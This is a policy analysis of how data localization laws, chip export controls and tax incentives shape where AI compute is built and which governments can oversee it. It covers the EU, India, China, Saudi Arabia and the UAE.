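Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, so European data law could account for no more than that share even if it were the reason for every AI chip in the EU. The true figure must be much lower, because JUPITER is a scientific instrument that governments paid for, and companies have other reasons to put AI chips in Europe, such as spare power and nearby users. The GDPR may have kept some inference in Europe that would otherwise have gone to Virginia, but there is no sign that it brought a frontier training cluster.

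European rules have so far mostly added European oversight to that of foreign governments, because foreign companies still hold most of the market and can meet residency requirements from their own European sites. European governments have made little use of this added authority, at least for AI. They know how much water a data centre uses but not how many accelerators it contains. The AI Act's duty to notify the Commission of very large training runs applies whether or not the data centres are in Europe.

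European-owned providers have begun to replace American ones in limited areas under France's SecNumCloud certification, and levels 3 and 4 of the new Act would extend this to sensitive public work across the Union. Washington would lose little capacity for compute-based oversight, since ministries' documents and police files have little to do with frontier training. It would lose more if Parliament extended the ownership rules to private companies, and more still if European-owned providers then rented out gigafactory-sized clusters. A European authority might then be the only one able to ask who the customers were, and the present register would not give it that information.

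## India

Foreign cloud companies have promised to build tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centres in India, although no general law requires personal data to stay in the country. India is therefore a test of whether a data-centre boom needs a strict localization law. Kässi and Lehdonvirta rated India at level 2 of 6, later revised to level 1, well below their cut-off for a strict law. But the rating leaves out sector rules, including India's much stricter rule for payments.

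### The payment-data order

The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave payment companies six months to store all their payment data "in a system only in India". Companies could keep a copy abroad only for the foreign leg of an international payment. The central bank said it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the records of payment companies and their suppliers, and it required an approved auditor to confirm that each company had complied. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers for not complying, and it lifted the last of these bans in August 2022.

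The order restricts where payment data is stored much more than where it is processed. A later Reserve Bank of India FAQ with the same title lets companies process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. A bank could run a fraud-detection model on chips in Singapore as long as it met that deadline. The order therefore creates demand for data storage in India but little demand for AI chips there.

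### From strict bills to a flexible Act

Successive governments' drafts of a general privacy law started out strict and became steadily looser.

| Text | What had to stay in India |
|---|---|
| 2018 draft bill | A copy of most personal data; "critical" data could be processed only in India |
| 2019 bill, withdrawn in 2022 | "Sensitive" data, such as health and financial records, though copies could go abroad on conditions; "critical" data, with narrow exceptions |
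| 2022 draft | Nothing in particular, but data could go only to approved countries |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Nothing in particular; data can go anywhere except countries the government names |
| 2025 Rules | Whatever personal data the government specifies, if a "significant data fiduciary" handles it |

The 2023 Act leaves stricter sector rules in force, so the payment order still applies. The measure in the last row of the table could still lead to broad localization. A data fiduciary is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The government can designate a data fiduciary as significant because of the amount and sensitivity of its data, or because of risks to people's rights, elections or national security.

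Under rule 13 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), these large data handlers, which the government chooses, must keep in India any personal data that the government specifies, along with traffic data about how that data moves. A committee appointed by the government recommends which data to specify. It must include officials from the ministry and may include officials from other departments, but the rule doesn't mention outside experts.

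The Rules don't specify what kinds of data might be on the list. While the Rules were still in draft, the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in objected in *DPDP Rules, 2025* that the new law had dropped the earlier categories of sensitive and critical data, so the duty could apply to any data the Act covers. Technology companies also objected to the clause, but Aryan and Mookerji (2025) reported that the government was unlikely to change it, and the final text kept it. The government did reword a separate rule on transfers so that it starts by allowing them, as SFLC.in (2025) noted in a comparison of the two versions.

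If the government used this power broadly, it would affect AI more than the payment order does, because the power has no exception for processing abroad. For example, if the list included health records, a large hospital chain that wanted an AI model to read them would have to run the model on chips in India. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government summary, suggests narrower use, with local storage only "where needed".

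None of this is in force yet. The main rules take effect eighteen months after publication, and *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, September 2026) still gave the date as 13 May 2027. A Data Protection Board will enforce the Act, with fines of up to 500 million rupees (nearly $6 million) for breaches without a higher specified penalty. The government had not filled any of the Board's posts by 14 November, according to *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

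The government may be moving faster on its own data. Madhyamam's *India Secures Government Data* (2026) reported in October that the government had decided to put this data wholly under Indian control and move away from foreign servers and cloud services. If it does, India will follow the EU's shift from rules on location to rules on ownership, at least for the public sector.

### What companies have announced and what is running

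Most of India's data-centre boom consists of plans.

| Stage | What it covers | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Data centres of every kind | About 1.5 GW | 2025 |
| Available to subsidised users | AI chips in the IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 | Late 2025 |
| Under way | Investment in data centres | Nearly $70 billion | February 2026 |
| Announced | Further investment | $90 billion | February 2026 |
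| Land only | Sites that developers have set aside | Over 10.5 GW | June 2026 |

The two investment totals come from IANS's *Budget 2026–27 fuels India's rise as a global hub for cloud*. "Under way" can mean anything from signed contracts to a nearly finished building. The land figure comes from a report by the stockbroker ICICI Securities, which ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) summarises. That figure is about seven times India's running capacity, and developers could leave much of the land empty. India's data centres of all kinds together had only slightly more power than Colossus 2 in Memphis uses for computing.

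ICICI Securities puts the commitments of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at $80.5 billion. Google announced $15 billion over five years in October 2025 for a site at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with the Indian telecoms company Airtel and AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Adani group and an American data-centre company. Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years in December, including a new cloud region in Hyderabad. Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, so the combined total may include spending on warehouses.

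Indian groups have made even larger promises. In February 2026 Reliance said it would invest about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Reliance had begun building at Jamnagar in Gujarat and expected about 120 megawatts there in the second half of 2026. That would be a substantial AI site, but with only about a tenth of the power of the largest American ones.

The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, is much smaller but already has chips in use. Singh and Sengupta put its budget at about 100 billion rupees, or $1.14 billion. Indian companies such as Yotta, E2E Networks and Jio offer chips they own or will install, and the Mission pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for approved users instead of buying chips itself. The 38,000 chips on offer are of several makes and are spread over many sites. Even if each matched an H100, together they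 would have less than 3 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

### What drove the build-out

The timing suggests that India didn't need a general localization law to attract foreign cloud companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each opened their first Indian cloud region between 2015 and 2017, before the payment order and the first draft bill. Google and Amazon each announced a second region in 2020, while the 2019 bill was before Parliament. They may have been preparing for a strict law, so the bill could have had some effect even though it was later abandoned. The large AI commitments came in 2025, when the general rules were much looser than those in the bill.

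Sector rules probably explain some of India's ordinary data centres. Payment records have to stay in the country, and banks usually want the systems that use those records nearby. However, payment records could not plausibly fill a gigawatt AI campus. The payment rule also complicates Kässi and Lehdonvirta's comparison, which counts India as a country without a tight law even though one of its largest data-heavy industries is under a strict localization duty.

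Market size is a better explanation for much of the inference capacity. India has hundreds of millions of internet users, and serving them from Mumbai is faster than serving them from Virginia. Market size doesn't explain the sites meant to serve customers in other countries. For those, ICICI Securities points to capacity limits in Europe, North America and the rest of Asia, and to the undersea cables that land at Mumbai and Chennai. India's room for new power supply is an attraction, but its slow grid connections are an obstacle. India also did fairly well in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model.

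Government incentives have become more generous. Data centres gained infrastructure status in 2022, which makes long-term finance easier to get, and several states offer cheap land or power. The 2026 budget then offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. Without it, a foreign company that used an Indian data centre risked Indian tax claims on its worldwide income.

According to the Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026), the tax exemption lasts 21 years and requires the foreign company to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The government's Press Information Bureau adds that domestic sales stay under the ordinary tax rules. If the data centre belongs to a related company, the tax authorities will accept a declared profit of 15 per cent of its costs without a detailed audit. An Indian subsidiary that spends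 10 billion rupees running a data centre for its American parent can therefore declare a profit of 1.5 billion rupees and expect no dispute. Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026), in *Rewiring digital nexus*, confirm that the Finance Act 2026 made the scheme law but think it leaves several questions open.

The tax holiday rewards companies for bringing foreign customers' work to India, which is almost the opposite of a localization law that makes them keep Indian data there. According to Outlook Business' *AI Booster*, the aim is to make India an export hub for cloud computing. In Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model, the tax holiday would lower the price of local computing rather than raise the share that a firm must do locally. If that price fell below the price elsewhere, a firm would have reason to move all its work to India, including training that no localization law covers.

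The tax holiday can't have triggered the largest foreign commitments, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already promised $67.5 billion between October and December 2025. The companies may have expected the tax holiday, though, and it gives them a reason to complete the investments they announced.

American chip policy seems to have allowed the boom more than caused it. The AI Diffusion Framework would have limited how many advanced chips India could import. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, and the big AI announcements followed within months. Removing the limits made large clusters possible in India, but also in dozens of other countries that have attracted far less investment.

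### What India's government can learn

In April 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's verified name and contact details, ownership, period of hire and purpose for using the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after a customer leaves. The agency wanted them for investigating cyberattacks, but they are close to what advocates of know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI compute have proposed. The main gap is that providers don't have to record how many AI chips a customer uses or report large customers unprompted, so officials must already know which customer to ask about.

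Once the 2025 privacy Rules take effect, companies will have to keep personal data and logs of its processing for at least a year, even when a cloud provider does the processing, and the government will be able to demand information for certain purposes, such as national security. The logs would show, for instance, that a company had processed customers' medical notes, but not necessarily how much computing it used. A training run on public text might leave few such records.

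Under the tax holiday's original scheme, the government had to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name, which could have given officials a record of which foreign companies were computing where. An amending Bill, which was before Parliament in August 2026, would remove both approvals. Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reports that Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the change because it didn't want a tax measure to turn into an approval scheme with conditions on investment or capacity. The change would make investing simpler but deprive India of that official record.

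Requiring customers to use an Indian reseller makes domestic customers easier to oversee, because it puts a company in India between them and the foreign provider. It doesn't help with oversight of a foreign developer that rents an Indian cluster from a foreign cloud company, which is the customer most likely to be training a very large model.

The government knows most about the users it subsidises. Applicants for chips from the IndiaAI Mission have to show that they are eligible and describe their project. These user checks are meant to decide who deserves public money and don't amount to a safety review. In April 2025, for example, the Mission chose the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model and allocated it 4,096 H100s for six months. On the assumptions that Heim and colleagues used for the old American threshold, that many chips could perform at most about 1.4 × 10^25 operations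 in that time. Officials therefore knew in advance about a project that could have exceeded the EU's threshold for extra duties, although India has no reporting threshold of its own. Singh and Sengupta warn that this knowledge may not last beyond the initial award, since India lacks a coordinated way to govern how models change after training.

India keeps no register of AI chips in privately funded clusters and does not require reports of training runs on them. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. In October 2026 a minister promised a consultation paper on AI within a month, but *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 6 December that it still had not appeared.

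### What the United States can learn

The US government can give orders to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so it could find out who rents their chips in India, and how many each customer rents, provided the companies control the records and Indian rules on disclosure to foreign states don't prevent it. The reseller requirement makes this slightly harder. If the reseller is the American company's own subsidiary, the parent can probably get the customer's name, but an independent Indian reseller might be the only one who knows it.

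The United States has much less access to the chips in the IndiaAI Mission or at Reliance's site in Jamnagar. It can ask Nvidia what it sold and to whom, but there is no American operator to ask how the chips are being used. Projects shared by American and Indian companies are an intermediate case. At Visakhapatnam, Google could identify its own cloud customers, but its Indian partners may know more about the buildings, the power supply and any other tenants.

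American-operated capacity in India is likely to grow. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of Indian projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, but their data ended in late 2024, a year before the three companies' largest announcements. If those companies build what they have promised, Washington will have legal authority over a much larger share of India's AI compute. If Reliance and Adani also build what they have promised and run the sites themselves, India could have several gigawatts of computing whose users only the Indian government could identify. At present, it would have to request the records from each company separately.

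## China

China restricts data exports more tightly than the EU or India, yet some of its leading AI companies have trained models abroad. Its data laws give these companies reasons to train at home, while American export controls make the best chips easier to use in other countries. China is therefore a good case for judging whether data laws or export controls have more influence over where frontier models are trained.

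### What has to stay in the country

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, applies to operators of critical information infrastructure, the systems behind services such as energy, transport, finance and government. According to Networks Asia's *New China Cybersecurity Law comes with data protection fangs*, these operators must keep in China the personal data and "important data" they collect or produce there. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extends this duty to any company that handles personal information about more than a set number of people. The Data Security Law, passed the same year, covers all kinds of data, including industrial and mapping records that contain no names.

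China has no single list of important data. Article 21 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), requires the authorities to grade data by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it could cause. Ministries and regions then draw up catalogues for their own fields. A stricter category, core data, covers matters such as national security and the "lifelines of the national economy". The sector rules can be very detailed. DLA Piper's *New guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) describes February 2026 guidance for the car industry that exempts the source code of software updates a carmaker has already filed with the market regulator to fix a defect.

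The laws mostly concern storage and export, but they also affect where companies can run AI models, because Chinese regulators treat remote access from abroad as an export. If a hospital in Shanghai let a model in Singapore read its patients' files, the hospital would be exporting them even if it kept the originals on its own servers.

These rules have clearly moved some data storage, but storage requires very few AI chips. In 2018, for example, Apple transferred its Chinese users' iCloud accounts to a state-owned operator in Guizhou province to comply with Chinese law.

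### The export assessment and its relaxation

The Personal Information Protection Law gives companies three main ways to send personal data abroad. The strictest is a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which considers why the company wants to send the data, how much there is, how sensitive it is and how well the destination's laws would protect it. A company with less data to send can sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026), the detailed rules for certificates took effect only on 1 January 2026.

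In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the system. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) gives the new thresholds in English. The thresholds are based on the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Personal data from an operator of critical infrastructure, in any amount | Security assessment |
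| Ordinary personal data of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive personal data of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

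Sensitive data includes health and financial records, people's movements and anything about children under 14. The rules exempt personal data that a company has to send abroad to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking, or to manage its staff. Approval after an assessment now lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it.

The relaxation also changed who has to identify important data. A company doesn't need to request an assessment on the grounds that its data is important unless the authorities have told it so or announced it publicly. Free-trade zones can go further by listing the data that still needs checks and letting all other data leave China without them. Shanghai expanded its list in May 2026, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026).

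Another exception lets a company bring foreign personal data into China, process it there and send it out again without any of the three checks, provided it adds no Chinese personal or important data. A Chinese data centre could therefore run AI models for customers in Indonesia without subjecting their data to the export rules. Like India's tax holiday, this makes it easier to bring foreign computing work into the country.

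Kässi and Lehdonvirta placed China at level 6, where companies need a permit for every transfer. That rating now looks too strict for ordinary personal data but still fits important data fairly well. The law firms' guides also suggest the 2024 rules made only a limited change. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) says they raised the thresholds but kept the system's preference for local processing.

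Regulators have also begun to enforce the remaining rules more visibly. In July 2026 the Shanghai office of the CAC fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for exporting personal data without meeting the assessment requirements. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the largest fine yet under the cross-border rules. In serious cases the law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Conventus Law reported that the Shanghai office had publicised two smaller cases in January, one against a hotel company that had applied for an assessment.

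### Training abroad, tuning at home

By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said the practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. The Chinese companies typically leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. This complied with American rules at the time because the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Framework.

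DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect, and it was working closely with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou.

Data law kept Chinese companies from moving some training abroad. People in the industry told the Financial Times that these companies had to stay in China to customise a model with a Chinese client's data, because they could not take private data out of the country. This is the most direct evidence that localization affects where AI companies compute, but it comes from unnamed sources in a single article. It also fits the expectation that localization affects tuning for a single client more than training a general model.

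Data law strongly affected Tesla's driving system in China, which is a specialised model rather than a general one and needs mostly local data. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let the company send driving video abroad for training, while the United States would not let it train in China. Tesla could not leave out the protected data, because the system has to learn from Chinese roads.

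Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has looked for chips in several countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused it of breaking American export rules. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios said the company had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train models. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios's account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

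Moonshot then sought remote access to chips in Europe, Hess (2026) reported in early November in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. It was mainly interested in inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A Chinese company may well want to run inference in Europe to serve users there, so only the questions about training look like an effect of the chip shortage at home.

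### Washington's response in 2026

The Trump administration first dealt with chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. The same rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in another country under a US arms embargo.

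According to Crowell & Moring, an American law firm, the guidance was necessary because exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Biden administration had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. The guidance confirmed that the older requirement still applied, but allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice.

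The guidance made it harder for Chinese companies to own advanced chips abroad but did not stop them from renting. When Alibaba rents from a Malaysian operator, a company outside China has records of what Alibaba used. If a Chinese subsidiary instead owns the chips and runs the data centre itself, there may be no such company, though the host government can still inspect the site. By discouraging ownership, the guidance may have made Chinese training abroad slightly easier for outsiders to follow.

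A further American rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next large model in November but may now have to wait until 2027, partly because of the chip rule and partly because American companies have made it harder for Z.AI to train on their models'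 output.

These are forecasts, and licences could reduce the losses. But the companies expect to lose something they can't easily replace in China. The Business Times reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so the chips may stay where they are while their users change. In that case, Malaysia's share of the world's AI compute would hardly change, but Chinese developers would have less of it.

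### What Beijing can see

Officials in Beijing can find out about large data centres in China in several ways, most of which have little to do with data law. In 2022 the government approved eight computing hubs and ten data centre clusters under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which encourages companies to build inland, where power and land are cheaper. Huawei's site at Horinger is in one of the clusters. New projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year normally need an official energy review before construction. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, roughly the threshold for the EU's register, but Chinese officials get the information before the site is built.

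The move to Chinese chips should also help Beijing track frontier compute. Huawei and a few other companies make most of these chips, so Beijing can ask them who their customers are. It may know less about the many Nvidia chips that smugglers brought into China.

China also registers AI services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion. Officials can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithm works. If they also learn the size of the model, they can estimate how much computing the training took, using the common rule of about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text:

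training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a conventional model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold for extra duties. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for these the calculation should count only the parameters in use.

China has no such threshold, and its registration rules were meant mainly to control what AI services tell the public. They don't cover models that a company keeps for research or internal use, but they apply wherever the training took place. If ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia and offers it in Shanghai, the CAC can question ByteDance about it just as if the chips were in Horinger. Beijing gets this information by controlling access to the Chinese market rather than by requiring localization.

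The data laws also give the state more direct powers. Under Article 30 of the Data Security Law, companies that handle important data must send regulators periodic reports on how much they hold, what they do with it and what risks it faces. Rules that took effect in August 2026 govern how companies carry out the risk assessments for these reports, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. Draft rules from the same month would require large handlers of personal data to register and set up oversight committees, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026). Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies seek data for a criminal or national-security investigation.

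None of this amounts to a register of training runs. A risk report might record that a hospital group gave a million scans to an AI developer, but not how many chips the developer used. An official could, however, ask for the cloud provider's usage records, which a Chinese company would hold on servers in China.

Beijing has also begun to pay more attention to Chinese AI abroad. China Briefing's *China's New ODI Regulation* (2026) reports that new rules on outbound investment introduce security reviews and data controls. The rules could give officials a record of companies that build data centres overseas. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

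In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models running on overseas servers if the models contained restricted technology. Foreign users could still use a model hosted in China over the internet, and Chinese companies with their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered models for release and licensing overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

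If Beijing adopts these controls, it will have a better record of which Chinese models are on foreign servers. The controls would also work like a localization rule for AI models, since a developer could serve foreign customers from China more easily than by placing a restricted model near them. Unlike the data laws, which restrict what goes into a model, they would restrict the model itself. It is less clear how the controls would apply to a model that a Chinese company had trained abroad.

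### What outsiders can see

Other governments can see much less. They have satellite pictures and the CAC's published list of registered AI services and the companies behind them, but they can't tell from either which company is using the chips at a particular site, or for what.

In the EU and India, Washington can often ask an American cloud company for information. This hardly works in China, where foreign companies generally have to offer public cloud services through local partners. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud there, and Chinese partners operate Amazon's. Beijing is therefore for the most part the only overseer, whereas European data rules have added European governments as overseers alongside Washington. Beijing's position has more to do with China's licensing rules for cloud companies than with its data laws.

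Data law also blocks some of the remaining sources of information. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Without that approval, a Chinese cloud company could not lawfully hand over customer records stored in China in response to an American subpoena.

Outsiders therefore rely heavily on leaks and journalism. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). These servers usually hold eight chips, so the deal would have covered about 256 chips. That is a tiny cluster by frontier standards, and outsiders still can't determine whether the deal existed.

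China's own chips will make frontier compute harder to track, because the US government can ask Nvidia, but not Huawei, for its sales records. The Chinese government is also wary of American attempts to track chips after export, and in 2025 it questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in the H20.

### Data law or chip policy

Chip policy explains most of the large moves in frontier training, though data law explains some smaller ones, mainly where a company needs protected Chinese data.

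| What happened | Influence of data law | Influence of chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance trained in Southeast Asia | Little, because much of the training data could be used abroad | Strong |
| Tuning on Chinese clients' data stayed in China | Strong | Pulled the other way |
| DeepSeek trained in China | No clear sign | Strong, because it already had chips and worked with Huawei |
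| Tesla could not send its Chinese video abroad for training | Strong | Stopped it from training in China instead |
| Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal | None | Strong |

The timing suggests that chip restrictions drove Chinese companies to train offshore. China relaxed its data export rules in March 2024, but the Financial Times' sources said offshore training had grown steadily since the US moved to restrict the H20, more than a year later. The relaxed rules may have made it easier to send some training data abroad, but they can't explain why companies went to places with better Nvidia chips. Chip supply also limits what companies can build in China. King & Wood Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* warns investors in Chinese data centres that export controls affect construction schedules, especially for projects that need many GPUs.

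Kässi and Lehdonvirta's quota model shows why China's data law and American chip controls have such different effects. In the model, data law sets the share of computing that must stay in China, while chip controls raise the price of computing there. Suppose 5 per cent of a Chinese developer's work involves protected data, computing in China costs twice as much as computing abroad, and α is 0.5, as in the earlier example. The developer does the other 95 per cent abroad. The table compares a stricter data law with a complete loss of foreign computing.

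| | Compute in China | Compute abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Data law doubles the protected share to 10 per cent | 9.1 | 82.0 | 91.1 |
| Chip policy ends all foreign access | 27.6 | 0 | 27.6 |

The numbers are invented, and the model assumes the developer can buy as much computing in China as it is willing to pay for. Chips are scarce, so it might get much less. Even so, ending foreign access moves far more computing to China than doubling the protected share does, and it also cuts total computing by almost three quarters.

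Localization in China makes computing more visible to the Chinese government and less visible to everyone else, but it accounts for only part of the difference. Without the three data laws, the US government would still have no authority over Huawei's customer records, and Chinese officials would still review new data centres and register AI services. The laws' main effect is to keep records within reach of Chinese regulators and away from foreign investigators.

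American chip policy may now make Chinese companies' computing harder to track. When these companies trained in Malaysia, a foreign operator knew how many chips they used, and a foreign government could inspect the site. If the November rule works as intended, Chinese companies will have less computing power in total, but a larger share of their training will take place in China, where only Beijing can demand information about it.

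## The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are building AI data centres much larger than their populations need, using chips that the United States supplies with conditions attached. Their build-out is a good test of whether AI compute can spread to new countries and stay under oversight that governments have agreed in advance. Each country requires some kinds of data to stay within its borders, but neither has a general localization law.

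### Which data has to stay

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law started strict and became looser, as India's did. The 2021 text barred most transfers abroad unless the regulator approved them. The government amended the law in 2023, before it took effect. Companies can now send personal data to countries that protect it adequately or rely on safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's level 5 rating seems to fit the 2021 text better than the amended one. The details may change again, since DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) counts three recent draft consultations related to the law.

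The UAE has several privacy regimes. A 2021 federal law covers most private companies and allows transfers on similar grounds. It excludes government data, as well as health and banking data that have their own laws. Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own commercial law and courts, and their own privacy rules that resemble the GDPR. A fund manager in the Dubai zone may therefore follow different transfer rules from a retailer outside it.

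| Data | Where it has to be | Who can allow exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi personal data in general | Anywhere, with adequate protection or approved safeguards | The data and AI authority, SDAIA |
| Saudi banks' data in the cloud | In Saudi Arabia, in principle | The central bank |
| Saudi government data in the cloud | Generally in Saudi Arabia | The communications and cybersecurity regulators |
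| UAE personal data in general | Anywhere, with adequate protection, a suitable contract, consent or a similar ground | The UAE Data Office decides which countries are adequate |
| UAE health data | In the UAE, for both storage and processing | The health authorities |
| UAE banks' main customer records | In the UAE | The central bank |
| Personal data in the two financial free zones | Anywhere, on GDPR-style conditions | Each zone's data protection commissioner |

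The UAE's health rule matters most for AI because it covers processing and also applies in the free zones. A Dubai hospital that wants a model to read its scans needs chips in the UAE unless an exception applies, such as the one for remote treatment by doctors abroad. The banking rules mostly create demand for storage.

### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia has also drafted a law that would let foreign law apply inside data centres on Saudi soil, which is nearly the reverse of localization. Lawyers call such a site a data embassy, and Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if an attack destroyed its computers at home.

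A data embassy works roughly like this:

1. Two governments agree that a particular data centre, or a closed-off part of one, will be subject to the guest country's law.
2. The guest country, or a company operating under its law, moves data and software in.
3. Anyone who wants the data has to go through the guest country's courts. The host promises to stay out or, in some versions, to help enforce those courts' orders.
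4. The host keeps some right to end the arrangement.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published its draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), the draft barely mentions AI outside its title. It has three classes of hub. A foreign government runs a private hub for its own use, and an approved operator runs an extended hub under a guest country's law. A Saudi company runs a virtual hub for foreign customers, whose data stays under the law of their home country. Bahrain passed a similar law for foreign cloud customers in 2018.

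Suppose a building outside Riyadh holds 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Japan is the foreign country. The table shows who could find out what is happening in the building. The answers about inspection are partly inference, because the draft is clearer about whose law governs the data than about who may enter the building.

| | Private hub run by Japan's government | Extended hub run by a Japanese company | Virtual hub run by a Saudi company |
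|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand customer data | Japan | Japan | Japanese courts, with Saudi help to enforce their orders |
| Who can inspect the chips | Japan, since the site has immunities like an embassy's | Japan, and perhaps Saudi Arabia | Probably Saudi Arabia |
| What Saudi Arabia can do in a crisis | End the agreement | Withdraw its approval | Intervene to protect its national interests |
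| What the United States can do | Attach conditions to the chip licence | The same | The same |

In the first column, Saudi Arabia hosts a data centre but has little of the usual authority over it. This weakens the argument that localization helps oversight, because a host country can agree to give up authority over its own territory to attract business.

The virtual hub divides authority differently. Japan's courts could order the Saudi company to produce a customer's data, but a log of how many chips the customer used might count as the company's own business record. If so, a Japanese official trying to measure a training run would have to ask the Saudi government for the log. A provider with customers from 20 countries might also answer to 20 governments, each with a claim to part of the records, even though all the chips were in one place.

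CMS suggests that hubs could help companies meet other countries' localization rules. This would work only if those countries agreed to treat a data centre in Saudi Arabia as domestic, but laws that name a territory usually require the data to be physically located there.

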